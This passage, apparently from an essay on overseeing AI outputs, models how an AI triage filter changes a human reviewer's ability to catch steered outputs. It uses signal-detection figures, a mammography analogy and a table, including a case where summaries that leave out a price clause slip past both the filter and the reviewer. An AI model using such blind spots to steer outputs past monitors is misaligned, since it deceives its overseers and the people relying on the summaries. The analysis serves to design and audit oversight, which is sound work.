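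They then read the mammograms again with marks and scores from an AI system calibrated for ordinary screening. Detection fell to 75% and false alarms to 14%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. An organization that shows reviewers a filter's verdicts on the items it selects may therefore lose part of the extra detection, though it also avoids many false alarms.

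In the earlier example, the reviewer had 2,000 outputs a day, 20 of them steered. Suppose an AI filter now sends the reviewer only the 200 that look riskiest, including 16 of the steered ones. The reviewer then has 144 seconds for each instead of 14.4, and 8% are steered instead of 1%. We also assume that the criterion falls from 1 to 0, about as much as it shifted among the radiologists, and that d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0 because the good outputs that reach the reviewer are the most suspicious-looking ones. The middle column of the table shows the result.

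| | No filter | Filter that recognizes most steering | Filter with the reviewer's blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Steered outputs among them | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Steered outputs caught | 8 | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| False alarms | 79 | 57 | 61 |

Triage helps in this case, even with the pessimistic assumption about d′. The last column shows the result if all 20 steered summaries leave out a price clause and both the filter and the reviewer read only the summaries. The filter can't distinguish these 20 from good summaries, so it passes two of them to the reviewer, the same tenth it would pass of any outputs. The reviewer can't distinguish them either, and flags the two no more often than good summaries. Without a filter, this reviewer would also catch fewer than one a day. But a colleague who remembered that A's prices tend to rise might have caught several if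 there were no filter, and with the filter 18 of the 20 never reach any person.

In Anthropic's approval study, the automated check and the testers missed some of the same commands, which suggests that real filters and reviewers share some blind spots. Triage can still work well when errors are unintentional, as it did in the large Swedish screening trial.

An organization can look for shared blind spots by checking a few of the outputs that its filter clears. In the example, 18 of the 1,800 cleared outputs (1%) are steered. Comparing 20 of the cleared outputs with their source documents each day would take 100 minutes, at five minutes each, and find about one steered output a week. Each steered output found could be a model for a new kind of test item.
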